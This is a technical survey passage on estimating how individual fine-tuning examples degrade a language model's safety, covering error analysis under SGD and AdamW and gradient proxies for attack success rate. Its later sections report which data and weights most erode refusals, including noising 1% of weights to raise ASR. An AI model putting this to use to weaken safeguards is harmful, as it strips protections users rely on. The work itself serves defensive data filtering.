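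In real training, the influence of earlier batches also seems to fade, although the pattern is less simple. Wang, Song and colleagues applied an approximate form of the unrolled estimate to Pythia-410M, a small language model, as it trained on 1% of a large text collection. A batch's estimated influence on the final model was high for a very short period at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, then rose gradually towards the end. The one-weight model reproduces the rise at the end but not the peak at the start.

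Hara and colleagues got similar results on two image datasets, with 20 epochs of training, whether they retraced every epoch or only the last one. That would make sense if the effect of examples seen in earlier epochs had mostly faded by the end of training. But their main test favoured retracing only the last epoch, because when they retrained the model to check the result, they left the selected examples out of that epoch only.

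The one-weight model can also be solved for batches and several epochs. The exact effect becomes (1 − (1 − η)ᵀ)/N and the estimate becomes Eη/B, so

$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{exact effect}}=\frac{\eta T}{1-(1-\eta)^T}$$

For small η, this ratio depends almost entirely on ηT. With 1,000 examples, one epoch, a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.001, the estimate is 58% too high. Halving the learning rate reduces the error to 27%. Adding a second epoch then restores ηT to its original value, and the error returns to 58%.

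When the loss curves downwards, the estimate is too small instead. Suppose the ordinary examples have the loss −θ²/2, so that each of them multiplies θ by 1 + η. At N = 10,000 the average effect of z is then 2.19, about 2,000 times the estimate. A real loss can't curve downwards forever, but this case shows that the error can grow exponentially, as the bound allows.

### When the ranking changes

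A filter needs only the order of the examples, so a tenfold overestimate would do no harm if it applied to all of them equally. It doesn't, because z's effect fades at a different speed in each direction of the weight space. Now give the model two weights, a and b, with the safety score S = −a − b. The loss on ordinary examples has curvature 1 along a (the stiff direction) and 0.01 along b (the flat direction). Consider two examples, added one at a time to ordinary data. At the starting weights, one has a gradient of −2 along a, the other has a gradient of −1 along b, and both have the same curvature as the ordinary examples. With η = 0.001 and N = 10,000:

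| | Example in the stiff direction | Example in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 1 |
| First-order estimate | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Exact effect | 0.0002 | 0.00095 |
| Influence-function estimate | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The dot product predicts that the stiff example does twice as much damage as the flat one, but the flat example does almost five times as much as the stiff one. The first-order estimate is nearly right for the flat example and ten times too high for the stiff one. Changing the threshold or the units of the score can't correct the ranking. With a dataset of 100 examples instead of 10,000, the dot product would rank the two correctly, and the order switches at about 1,600.

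Which examples lie in stiff directions? Wang, Song and colleagues use a common approximation of the Hessian as a sum over examples, in which each gradient adds curvature along its own direction. Directions that many examples share are therefore stiff. With S in place of their validation loss and a constant learning rate, their main formula becomes

$$\mathrm{effect}(z)\approx\eta\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L(z)-\eta\sum_{x\ \text{after}\ z}\big(\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(z)\big)\,\mathrm{effect}(x)$$

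with the safety gradient taken at the end of training. Each later example x reduces the effect of z to the extent that its gradient resembles z's and that x itself has an effect of the same sign. As Wang, Song and colleagues put it, a text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow it.

This suggests that the dot product will overstate the effects of common kinds of example and be more accurate for unusual ones. The bias can help a filter when the common kind is harmful, as it did with the 50 copies. But if the common kind is ordinary benign data with slightly positive dot products, its examples could rank above a rare example that does more damage. How often this happens in safety filtering has to be measured, since the two-weight model doesn't show where harmful examples lie in a real network.

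### Influence functions as the long-training limit

The influence-function estimates in the last table come from the approach of Koh and Liang. With the safety score in place of a test loss, it estimates the leave-one-out effect as

$$\frac1N\,\nabla S\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss at its minimum. There is no learning rate in this formula. It divides by the curvature in each direction, so flat directions count for more.

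A short calculation connects it to the dot product. Suppose that H, the safety gradient and z's gradient stay constant during training. An average update includes z with probability B/N and a share of 1/B, so it adds (η/N)∇L(z) to the difference between the runs, while the factor I − ηH shrinks what was already there. After T updates, the effect is

$$\frac1N\,\nabla S\cdot H^{-1}\big[I-(I-\eta H)^T\big]\nabla L(z)$$

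When training is short, the square bracket is close to ηTH, so the two Hessians cancel and leave Eη/B times the dot product. As training gets longer, the bracket approaches I, which leaves the influence-function formula. Each direction in weight space makes this transition when the product of η, T and its curvature is about 1. For 412 updates of plain gradient descent at η = 0.0001, that curvature is about 24. The dot product is a good approximation for directions much flatter than this, and influence functions are for much stiffer ones. In the two-weight model, the flat direction would need about a million examples to get as close to its long-run value as the stiff one does with 10,000.

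*Distributional Training Data Attribution* contains a theorem that makes the long-training limit precise for a loss that need not be convex. It concerns runs of stochastic gradient descent that settle at a local minimum. As training continues, the unrolled estimate of the change in the weights converges to the influence-function estimate, plus a possible component along directions in which the loss is exactly flat. The conditions are fairly demanding:

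- The learning rates must shrink over time, so that the sum of their squares is finite, but their own sum must be infinite.
- The weights, and the rate at which they respond to z, must stay bounded.
- The gradient and Hessian must be bounded and Lipschitz.
- At the minimum, z's gradient must have no component along exactly flat directions, and no other direction may be arbitrarily close to flat.
- Near the minima, continuous gradient descent must converge fast enough.

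Hu and colleagues' theorem is informative only when Tη, the number of updates times the learning rate, is small. Learning rates that sum to infinity are the opposite extreme. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred updates may lie in between, with the parameters converged along some directions and barely changed along others.

The same paper compares unrolling with influence functions on a small regression problem, predicting the strength of concrete. The correlation between the changes predicted by the two methods rose to about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. Almost none of the gradient of the measured output lay along flat directions, so the component that influence functions miss had little effect there.

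Hara and colleagues had already noted a resemblance between the two methods in 2019. Solving for the influence function by gradient descent gives a product of factors much like theirs. But their argument drops a term of order η at every step of that calculation. Over many steps, the dropped terms add up to nearly the whole answer, while the remaining product shrinks towards zero. The same problem arises with O(Tη²), because an error that is negligible at each update may not be negligible after T updates.

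### Published error bounds

Most published bounds apply to the unrolled estimate and limit its error in the weights, not in a safety score. They depend on smoothness constants that nobody knows for a large language model, so they are more useful for showing how the error scales than for calculating it.

Hara and colleagues give one bound for strongly convex losses, whose curvature in every direction lies between two positive numbers λ and Λ. Let h(a) be the length of z's update after every later update has shrunk it by a factor of 1 − ηa. If η is at most 1/Λ, the error is at most

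$$\sqrt{2\big(h(\lambda)^2+h(\Lambda)^2\big)}$$

Under the same assumptions, however, the true gap between the two runs is at most h(λ), which is smaller than the theorem's error bound. An estimate of zero for every example would therefore also satisfy the bound, so the theorem is not evidence that the unrolled estimate is accurate.

Their bound for non-convex losses assumes that gradients are no longer than G, that curvature is at most Λ and that the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant L. The learning rate is constant during a run but smaller for longer runs, at η = γ/√T for some constant γ. The error is then at most

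$$\frac{e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}\,\gamma^2\,T\,G^2L}{\Lambda}$$

Since ηT equals γ√T, the exponent is of order ΛηT, as in the derivation above. Longer runs use a lower learning rate, but ηT still grows with T, so the bound grows too. The bound is also loose, because the proof allows the two runs to diverge at the maximum rate from the first update, although at first they differ only by z's own update.

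Wang, Song and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't depend on T at all:

$$\tfrac{32}{3}\,G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}$$

They make the same assumptions about G and L, but let the learning rate fall as C/√(Tt) at update t and assume that the curvature also falls, staying below Λ/√t. The learning rates then add up to no more than 2C however long the run is, which limits the total distance that training can cover. The effect of a single example shrinks as T grows because each update becomes smaller, so a constant error bound gets worse relative to that effect, at least in proportion to √T. Under their assumptions, the error bound would shrink like 1/T if the proof started from the small gap that z creates and the curvature limit also held between the two runs.

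Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, extend the unrolled estimate to any chosen stretch of training. For a whole run, their bound is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big(\frac{LM^2}{2}+\epsilon M\Big)\big(e^{\Lambda\eta T}-1\big)$$

where ε limits how much removing z changes the Hessian of a batch, and M is the largest gap between the two runs. They assume a value for M instead of deriving one, although the gap can itself grow exponentially. They describe the result as a worst case, and in their experiments the estimate reached correlations of up to 0.99 with actual retraining.

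Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, propose a different second-order estimate, which adds up the changes in an example's influence from one update to the next. They contrast its polynomial error bound with the exponential one of Hara and colleagues:

$$2T^2(T+1)\,\ell\,C+\frac{T^2g}{N}$$

In this formula, ℓ is the smoothness constant, g is an upper bound on the length of the gradients, and C is now the farthest that the weights move from their starting point in any run on any subset of the data. Two runs that both stay within C of the same starting point can't end more than 2C apart, so an estimate of zero change would never be wrong by more than 2C in the weights. For a run of 25 updates, the polynomial bound is larger than 2C unless ℓ is below about 1/16,000.

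The estimate may still work well in practice. Tan and colleagues used it to choose training subsets of ImageNet, a large image dataset, after runs of 50, 100 and 200 epochs. Models trained on those subsets reached accuracies of 61.7%, 61.4% and 62.4% respectively, so training four times as long did not make the selection worse.

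## What Adam does to the estimate

The error analysis so far has assumed plain gradient descent, which few developers use to fine-tune language models. The default is Adam, as Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, and developers usually use its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient, which changes the dot product. It also carries information about past gradients from one update to the next, so a step in Hu and colleagues' proof no longer holds.

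### The AdamW update

Let bₜ be the average gradient over the batch at update t. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,b_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,b_t^2$$

All these operations apply to each weight separately. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ (which have nothing to do with the smoothness constant β) are often 0.9 and 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last 10 or so gradients and v the last 1,000 or so. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. AdamW corrects for this and then updates the weights:

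$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta w)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}$$

The numerator, or momentum, smooths out differences between batches. The denominator measures the usual size of that weight's gradient, so a weight with small gradients can move as fast as one with large gradients. The constant c, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

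The factor 1 − ηw is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly. It doesn't affect the ranking of examples at that update because, as *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out, the shrinkage is the same whichever example the model trains on.

### Rescaling can reverse the sign

Suppose a model has two weights, and ignore momentum for now. The gradient for the first weight usually has a size of about 1, and the gradient for the second about 0.1.

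| | First weight | Second weight | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient | 1 | −1 | |
| Example's gradient | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Usual gradient size, √v̂ | 1 | 0.1 | |
| Example's gradient after rescaling | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |

The raw dot product is positive, which indicates that the example is harmful. But Adam moves the second weight ten times as far as plain gradient descent would, and that movement makes the model safer. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on this example lowers the safety score by 0.003 under plain gradient descent but raises it by 0.006 with Adam's rescaling.

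If v̂ were the same for every weight, Adam's rescaling would multiply every score by the same number and not change the ranking. *OptiSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing data to suit the optimiser, notes that TracIn's dot product omits this rescaling.

### How an example changes later updates

Hu and colleagues' optimiser map g can include the rescaling, but their proof applies the same map in the run with z and the run without it. Under Adam, m and v differ between the two runs after z's update, so the next example would move the weights differently even if both runs had the same weights and gradient. As a result, each bracket in the proof, which compares one later update in the two runs, is no longer O(η²).

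Adam's m spreads z's gradient over many updates. With β₁ = 0.9, only a tenth of the gradient enters the update in which z appears. The next update includes 0.09 of it, the one after that 0.081, and the total gradually approaches one. Whatever remains when training ends never reaches the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that the total applied by the end of a 16-update window falls from 0.815 for a gradient in the first update to 0.100 for one in the last.

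With Adam, reordering the examples therefore changes the final weights by O(η), compared with O(η²) under plain gradient descent. Sweeney confirmed the difference by replaying short stretches of training in different orders. The variance between orders grew roughly as η² with AdamW and as η⁴ with plain gradient descent.

The effect is stronger in a short run that starts with m at zero. Over 25 updates, a gradient in the first update has a total weight of about 2.9, and one in the last update has 0.11. These totals average exactly one over all positions, because m̂ is a weighted average of the gradients so far. Momentum alone therefore adds little error to an estimate of the *expected* leave-one-out effect, as long as the estimate counts z's whole gradient and not just the first tenth. An estimate for one recorded run must account for z's position.

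The second average, v, is harder to handle. Let d = ∇L(θ, z)/B be z's share of the batch gradient b. Including z changes v by about 2(1 − β₂)bd at its own update, which is small because 1 − β₂ is 0.001. But the change lasts for about 1/(1 − β₂) = 1,000 updates and alters the step size in each one. Each alteration is of order η/1,000, so together they add up to order η.

If both averages are roughly steady and curvature is negligible, adding up the effects over all later updates gives

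$$\mathrm{effect}(z)\approx\eta\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}\left(1-\frac{m_i b_i}{v_i}\right)$$

where i runs over the weights. The 1 in the bracket is z's effect through m, and the other term is its effect through v. Take a weight with v = 1 and m = 0.5, where the batch gradient at z's update is also 0.5. The table gives the distance that z has moved this weight, as a multiple of ηd:

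| Updates, including z's own | Through m | Through v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.0003 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.651 | −0.002 | 0.649 |
| 100 | 1.000 | −0.024 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | −0.158 | 0.842 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | −0.248 | 0.752 |

In the long run, the change in v cancels a quarter of the effect. If every batch had the same gradient for this weight, the change in v would cancel the whole effect, because Adam would take a step of size η regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradients were mostly noise, m would be near zero and the rescaled dot product would be nearly right. The correction differs from weight to weight, so it can change the ranking of examples.

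Many fine-tuning runs last fewer than 1,000 updates, but the problem remains. When v starts at zero, the bias correction gives each squared gradient a larger share of v̂, and the sum of those shares, averaged over all positions in the run, is also one.

Adam's first step is close to a sign function, which also makes the proof's smoothness condition harder to meet. Each weight moves by η times b/(|b| + c), and the slope of that fraction at b = 0 is 1/c, or 100 million. Sweeney points out that c limits the size of the step but not, in general, its slope, and therefore assumes that v̂ stays above some positive number. That assumption fails at the start of training with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes pairs of small added matrices instead of the full weights. One matrix in each pair starts at zero, so the other's first gradient is exactly zero.

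### Preconditioned dot products

The cheapest remedy is to rescale, or precondition, each example's gradient with averages saved from a real training run. LESS, a method that Xia and colleagues published in 2024 for choosing instruction-tuning data, made this approach well known. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a paper on a software library for data attribution, write the rescaled direction as

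$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{\hat m^{(z)}}{\sqrt{\hat v^{(z)}}+c},\qquad m^{(z)}=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\nabla L(z),\qquad v^{(z)}=\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\nabla L(z)^2$$

Here m and v are the saved averages. Γ(z) is the direction in which Adam would move if the next batch contained only z, and the score is ∇S · Γ(z).

Chen and colleagues use a similar direction in INFUSER but leave the saved m out of the numerator, because every example shares it and they want to compare the examples' own gradients, not the optimiser's history. The square of an example's gradient has a weight of only 0.001 in v, so it matters mainly where that gradient is about thirty times larger than usual.

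Nikdan and colleagues simplify further by holding both averages fixed after a warm-up of s updates. The score becomes

$$\nabla S\cdot\big(a\odot\nabla L(z)\big),\qquad a=\frac{1-\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1^{s})\big(\sqrt{v/(1-\beta_2^{s})}+c\big)}$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Because a is the same for every example, a batch's update again splits neatly into one share per example. The saved momentum adds a fixed displacement, which affects the scores only by moving the point at which to take the target gradient. This is a second-order correction, and Nikdan and colleagues found second-order terms negligible at their learning rates.

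Both versions need a warm-up run to supply the averages. Without one, Adam's formula reduces each gradient entry to little more than its sign, so an example the model has already learned, with a gradient of 0.000001, would count as much as one with a gradient of 1. This is a problem for any score computed at the initial weights, such as GradShield's.

Many methods also replace the dot product with cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's magnitude. Chen and colleagues do this because longer answers had larger gradients in their setting, while Nikdan and colleagues do it because longer answers had smaller ones. The difference probably comes from whether the loss is summed or averaged over an answer's tokens. Cosine similarity removes either bias, but it no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect, because an example that moves the weights further has a larger effect.

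Preconditioning corrects the direction of z's own step. It doesn't account for z's influence on m and v in later updates.

### AdamW-influence

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows that influence to the end of training. Its method, AdamW-influence, is the AdamW counterpart of the unrolled estimate for plain gradient descent.

Under plain gradient descent, removing z from an update is the same as shifting the weights by ηd afterwards. Under AdamW, a shift in the weights would leave m and v as they were, with z's gradient still in them. Deng and colleagues therefore change the gradient itself. At the update s that uses z, they replace the batch gradient bₛ with bₛ − εd and differentiate with respect to ε, as in the unrolled estimate. Besides r, the rate at which the weights change, they track the rates p and q at which m and v change.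 At update s,

$$p_s=-(1-\beta_1)\,d,\qquad q_s=-2(1-\beta_2)\,b_s\odot d$$

Removing z lowers m by a tenth of d and changes v by a much smaller amount. At every later update, the batch no longer contains z, but its gradient still differs between the two runs because the weights differ. The difference is Hₜrₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss, and it feeds into both averages:

$$p_t=\beta_1 p_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)H_t r_t,\qquad q_t=\beta_2 q_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,b_t\odot H_t r_t$$

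The changes in the averages then move the weights:

$$r_{t+1}=(1-\eta w)\,r_t-\eta\left[\frac{D_t\odot p_t}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}}-\frac{E_t\odot q_t}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}\right]$$

$$D_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c},\qquad E_t=\frac{\hat m_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c)^2}$$

D is how strongly the step responds to m̂, and −E is how strongly it responds to v̂. The last formula also applies at update s, starting from rₛ = 0. The paper's combined formula for update s omits the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂, but the algorithm includes them. Replacing Deng and colleagues' validation loss with the safety score gives an estimated leave-one-out effect of ∇S(θ_T) · r_T. Without momentum and rescaling, the recurrence reduces to Hara and colleagues' formula.

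The method is a first-order expansion in z's weight, but the second average is not linear in the gradient. Removing z changes b² by −2bd + d², and the recurrence keeps only −2bd. With one example per batch, b equals d, so the actual change in b² is −d² but the recurrence uses −2d². It therefore estimates twice the actual immediate change in v.

Liu and Li (2026) derive essentially the same recurrence in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, a study of how one unusual batch affects later training. In simple test problems, they disturbed the weights, m and v separately. The effect on the loss peaked about 6 updates later for the weights, 16 for m and 26 for v.

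They also trained two small image classifiers and ranked possible changes to one batch by how much each would affect the loss over the next 12 updates. The full recurrence gave rank correlations of 0.888 and 0.762 with the true effects. Ranking by the exact effect after one update, without a Taylor approximation, gave only 0.545 and 0.566. So even an exact measurement of the effect of z's own update can be a mediocre predictor of the effect a few updates later.

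Deng and colleagues compute the scores of all examples in one backward pass through the training record. This takes about three times the memory and computation of the plain version, because it tracks m and v as well as the weights. They can't compress the gradients by random projection, the usual way to save memory, because projection mixes the entries of a gradient and Adam rescales each entry separately. In the language-model experiments, they instead tracked small random subsets of the weights and averaged the scores over ten subsets.

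### Matching the estimate to the optimiser

Deng and colleagues tested the method on 50 randomly chosen examples for each language model. They measured each example's trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect by retraining, then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the method's scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores put the examples in the right order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the right one.

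| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Version for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |

Standard deviations over five runs were below 0.02, so the differences are not noise. They come from matching the estimate to the optimiser, not from AdamW-influence being better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain version reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

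However, the runs were short and used low learning rates, and both estimates got worse at higher ones. The Llama run had 512 examples in batches of 8, or 64 updates. Its learning rate was scheduled to rise over the first 100 updates, so it stayed below 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the safety experiments typically use around 10⁻⁴. Both estimates also predicted the loss on ordinary text rather than a safety score. Because they carry z's effect through all later updates, the comparison doesn't show how well a preconditioned dot product would do.

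More accurate estimates of a single example's effect may not improve data selection much. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instruction data and kept only the best-scoring half of each batch. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.886 with AdamW-influence and 2.029 with the plain version. When they trained with LoRA and kept 80% of the data, perplexity was 1.859 and 1.872, a difference of about one standard deviation.

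Papers differ in a similar way over the original LESS experiments. *OptiSelect* reports that selection with Adam's rescaling consistently beat selection without it, while *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* stresses that the score without rescaling kept most of the benefit. Both can be true, because a filter only has to put examples on the right side of a threshold.

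## Making the safety score differentiable

Every estimate so far uses the safety gradient ∇S, but the scores that evaluators report, such as attack success rate (ASR), don't provide one. Most methods therefore use the gradient of a proxy safety score, and the choice of proxy changes what the dot product measures.

### Why attack success rate has no usable gradient

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

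Safety evaluations often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Suppose an answer to a harmful prompt can begin with "I" (logit 6) or "Sure" (logit 2). An update that moves the logits to 5.9 and 2.1 doesn't change the answer. The answer changes only when a different token becomes the most probable, so ASR changes in jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so a first-order estimate would give nearly every training example a score of zero.

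The grading is also a step function. A keyword test returns 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues' second measure is a whole-number grade from GPT-4.1, ranging from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

If the software instead samples each token at random according to its probability, the *expected* score is smooth:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(y)$$

Here x is a harmful prompt, y is an answer and s(y) is its score. A small change in the weights slightly changes the probability of each answer, so the sum has a gradient. But the sum runs over every possible answer, which is too many to compute. Sampling answers instead doesn't solve the problem by itself, because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, can't pass through a random choice of answer.

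Using a proxy's gradient adds an error that a small learning rate doesn't remove. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, give a bound with two parts. Suppose that the proxy's gradient, in the same units as the real one, differs from it by a vector of length at most ε. For a step ηu, the error in the predicted change is then at most

$$\eta\,\|u\|\,\epsilon+\tfrac12 M\eta^2\|u\|^2$$

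The second part is the curvature error of a single update, as before. The first part shrinks only in proportion to η, as does the estimate itself, so taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the relative error from a poor proxy.

### The first token of the answer

GradShield's proxy looks only at how the model begins its answer to a harmful prompt x:

$$S(\theta;x)=\mathrm{logit}_{\text{I}}(x)-\mathrm{logit}_{\text{Sure}}(x)$$

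Chat models often begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and a compliant answer with "Sure". The safety score can therefore be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the first token of the response. Logits are smooth functions of the weights, so computing the score's gradient takes one forward and one backward pass on a single prompt, without a generated answer or a judge. The score equals the logarithm of p(I)/p(Sure), so a value of 4 means that "I" is about 55 times as probable as "Sure".

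Hu and colleagues chose these tokens because the most likely first word switched from "I" to "Sure", as described earlier. In all three chat models, the logit difference began to fall when ASR began to rise. The evidence is training curves from a few runs on openly harmful data, so it is weaker for the harmless-looking examples that are most important for a filter to find.

A compliant answer can also begin with "I", so Hu and colleagues tested the proxy by rewriting every harmful example to begin with "I can help with this." Training on the rewritten examples still raised the logit of "Sure" significantly, and filtering with the same score caught most of them. The proxy seems to respond to a general shift towards compliance as well as to the first word.

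It could still fail for a model that refuses with "Sorry" or in another language, unless someone chooses new tokens. It also fails to detect when a model begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. It reveals little about unsafe behaviour other than failure to refuse, such as giving dangerous advice in response to an innocent question.

### Losses on harmful answers and refusals

The same idea works with longer text. S can be the loss on an answer that complies with a harmful prompt minus the loss on a refusal of the same prompt. S is high when the model gives the refusal a much higher probability than the harmful answer. If the harmful answer is just "Sure" and the refusal is just "I", S equals GradShield's logit difference.

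He and colleagues used a version of this in 2024. They scored each example z by

$$\hat g(z)\cdot\big(\bar g_{\text{harm}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

where ĝ(z) is the example's loss gradient scaled to length 1, and the other two terms are averages of such gradients over harmful answers and over refusals. This requires a set of paired answers, but the set can be small. Ten harmful instructions about illegal activities were enough in He and colleagues' main experiments. They computed the loss over only the first 10 tokens of each answer, which usually reveal whether the model is refusing.

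The refusals were essential. He et al. ranked the examples in two datasets with and without them, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked or the 100 lowest-ranked examples. The table gives the resulting ASR. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples gave an ASR of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly.

| Reference answers | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
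|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful answers minus refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With harmful answers alone, the Dolly ranking came out backwards. He et al. suspect a confounding factor but don't identify one. A plausible explanation is that much of the gradient on a harmful answer reflects the instruction's topic and the task of writing a fluent reply, rather than harm. Some of this also appears in the gradient on a refusal of the same instruction, so subtracting the refusal gradient removes the shared part.

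Even with refusals, the method can rank data poorly. When Wang and colleagues used it to divide datasets into five risk levels, ASR fell steadily from the riskiest level to the safest in only one of six settings.

A loss proxy can target any behaviour for which someone has examples. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* used such answers as the reference set and computed gradients on models that already showed the problem. A random insecure-code example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance for both. The paper used only unsafe answers, with no refusals, both here and in a filter that reduced ASR in three model families, so refusals may not be necessary in every setting.

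### Directions towards safe and unsafe models

Wang and colleagues avoid computing a safety gradient altogether. Their method, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), fine-tunes one copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples. It trains another copy to be safer with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The displacements from the original weights θ₀ then serve as directions:

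$$V^{\text{danger}}=\theta_{\text{unsafe}}-\theta_0,\qquad V^{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{safer}}-\theta_0$$

Let ΔWₘ(z) be the change that one gradient step on z would make to the model's m-th weight matrix. The risk score is

$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|}\cdot\Big(\hat V^{\text{danger}}_m-\hat V^{\text{safe}}_m\Big)$$

where the hats mean that each displacement has length 1. A high score means that training on z moves the model towards the unsafe copy more than towards the safer one.

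Dividing by the norm of ΔWₘ(z) counteracts a bias towards short answers, which Wang and colleagues traced to the loss. The first token of an answer and the end marker of a short answer are both hard to predict, and a short answer has few other tokens to lower its average loss. Answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while most longer answers had losses between 1 and 4. Without the division, the top-ranked examples had answers averaging 12 tokens, and training on them did less damage than training on lower-ranked examples.

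Apart from this scaling, the method treats safety as a linear function of the weights, but in a real model the slope changes. As Wang and colleagues moved Qwen3-8B towards its safer copy, the safety score rose at a rate of 1.01 per full displacement a fifth of the way there, and at only 0.52 three tenths of the way there.

They therefore compute the example's gradient at weights where safety is sensitive to further changes, using a separate starting point for each of the two directions. For Qwen3-8B, the starting point for the danger direction comes after 5,850 of the roughly 6,250 updates in a trial fine-tuning run. Finding these points requires extra training runs and many safety evaluations. Starting from insensitive weights instead lowered the ASR that the top-ranked examples produced from 71.3% to 38.4%.

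The choice of starting point may also account for some of SQSD's success in Wang and colleagues' tests. When the most sensitive starting point gave rankings that didn't match the outcome of fine-tuning, they sometimes switched to the third or fourth most sensitive.

A displacement contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including writing style and subject matter. Wang and colleagues show with a Taylor expansion that, before any scaling, the dot product of z's update with the danger displacement is roughly

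$$\eta\,\big[L(\theta_0,z)-L(\theta_{\text{unsafe}},z)\big]$$

So z scores high if the unsafe copy assigns its answer a higher probability than the original model does. If the unsafe training data contained many chatty replies, a harmless chatty reply could score high for that reason alone. The expansion is also rough, because it covers a whole fine-tuning run rather than a single update. The choice of unsafe data mattered. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the gap in ASR between the riskiest and safest fifths was 68.7 percentage points with one unsafe dataset and 42.5 with another.

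### Gradients through a judge model

A judge model can score whole answers, and if its weights are public, we can backpropagate through it. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines s(y) as J(y), the probability that the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gives to the label "safe". This probability varies smoothly, so the score no longer jumps between safe and unsafe.

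The random choice of tokens remains. To get past it, they replace each chosen token with a blend of all tokens:

$$\tilde y=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell+n}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ℓ contains the logits at that position, n is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is the positive temperature. Picking the token with the largest entry in ℓ + n is equivalent to sampling a token from the model. At a low temperature, the blend puts almost all its weight on that token but still changes smoothly with the logits.

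The judge has a different vocabulary, so a matrix P of zeros and ones matches up identical tokens. The chain rule then gives an estimate from N sampled answers:

$$\nabla S\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\partial J}{\partial\tilde y_i}\,P\,\frac{\partial\tilde y_i}{\partial\theta}$$

ASCENT uses 50 harmful prompts for each estimate. It also computes the judge's part of the derivative directly from the token weights, whereas the earlier version first passed them through an additional softmax. With this change alone, ASCENT's models had an ASR 6 to 8 percentage points lower in all 16 combinations of model and task.

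Qi, Wu and colleagues tested whether the gradient finds weights that matter for safety. They multiplied each weight's gradient by the typical spread of such weights, then added noise to the 1% of weights with the largest products. This raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B from 15.3% to 59.1%, while adding noise to a random 1% gave 15.6%. None of the competing methods, two of which use gradients of an ordinary loss, raised it above 37.6%. These methods also scale the weights differently, so the judge's gradient may not account for the whole advantage.

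The blending makes the estimate biased. At a high temperature, the judge receives mixtures of tokens that never occur in real text. At a low temperature, the blend barely responds to the logits except when two tokens are nearly tied, so most gradients are close to zero and a few are very large. Tokens with no exact match in the judge's vocabulary drop out.

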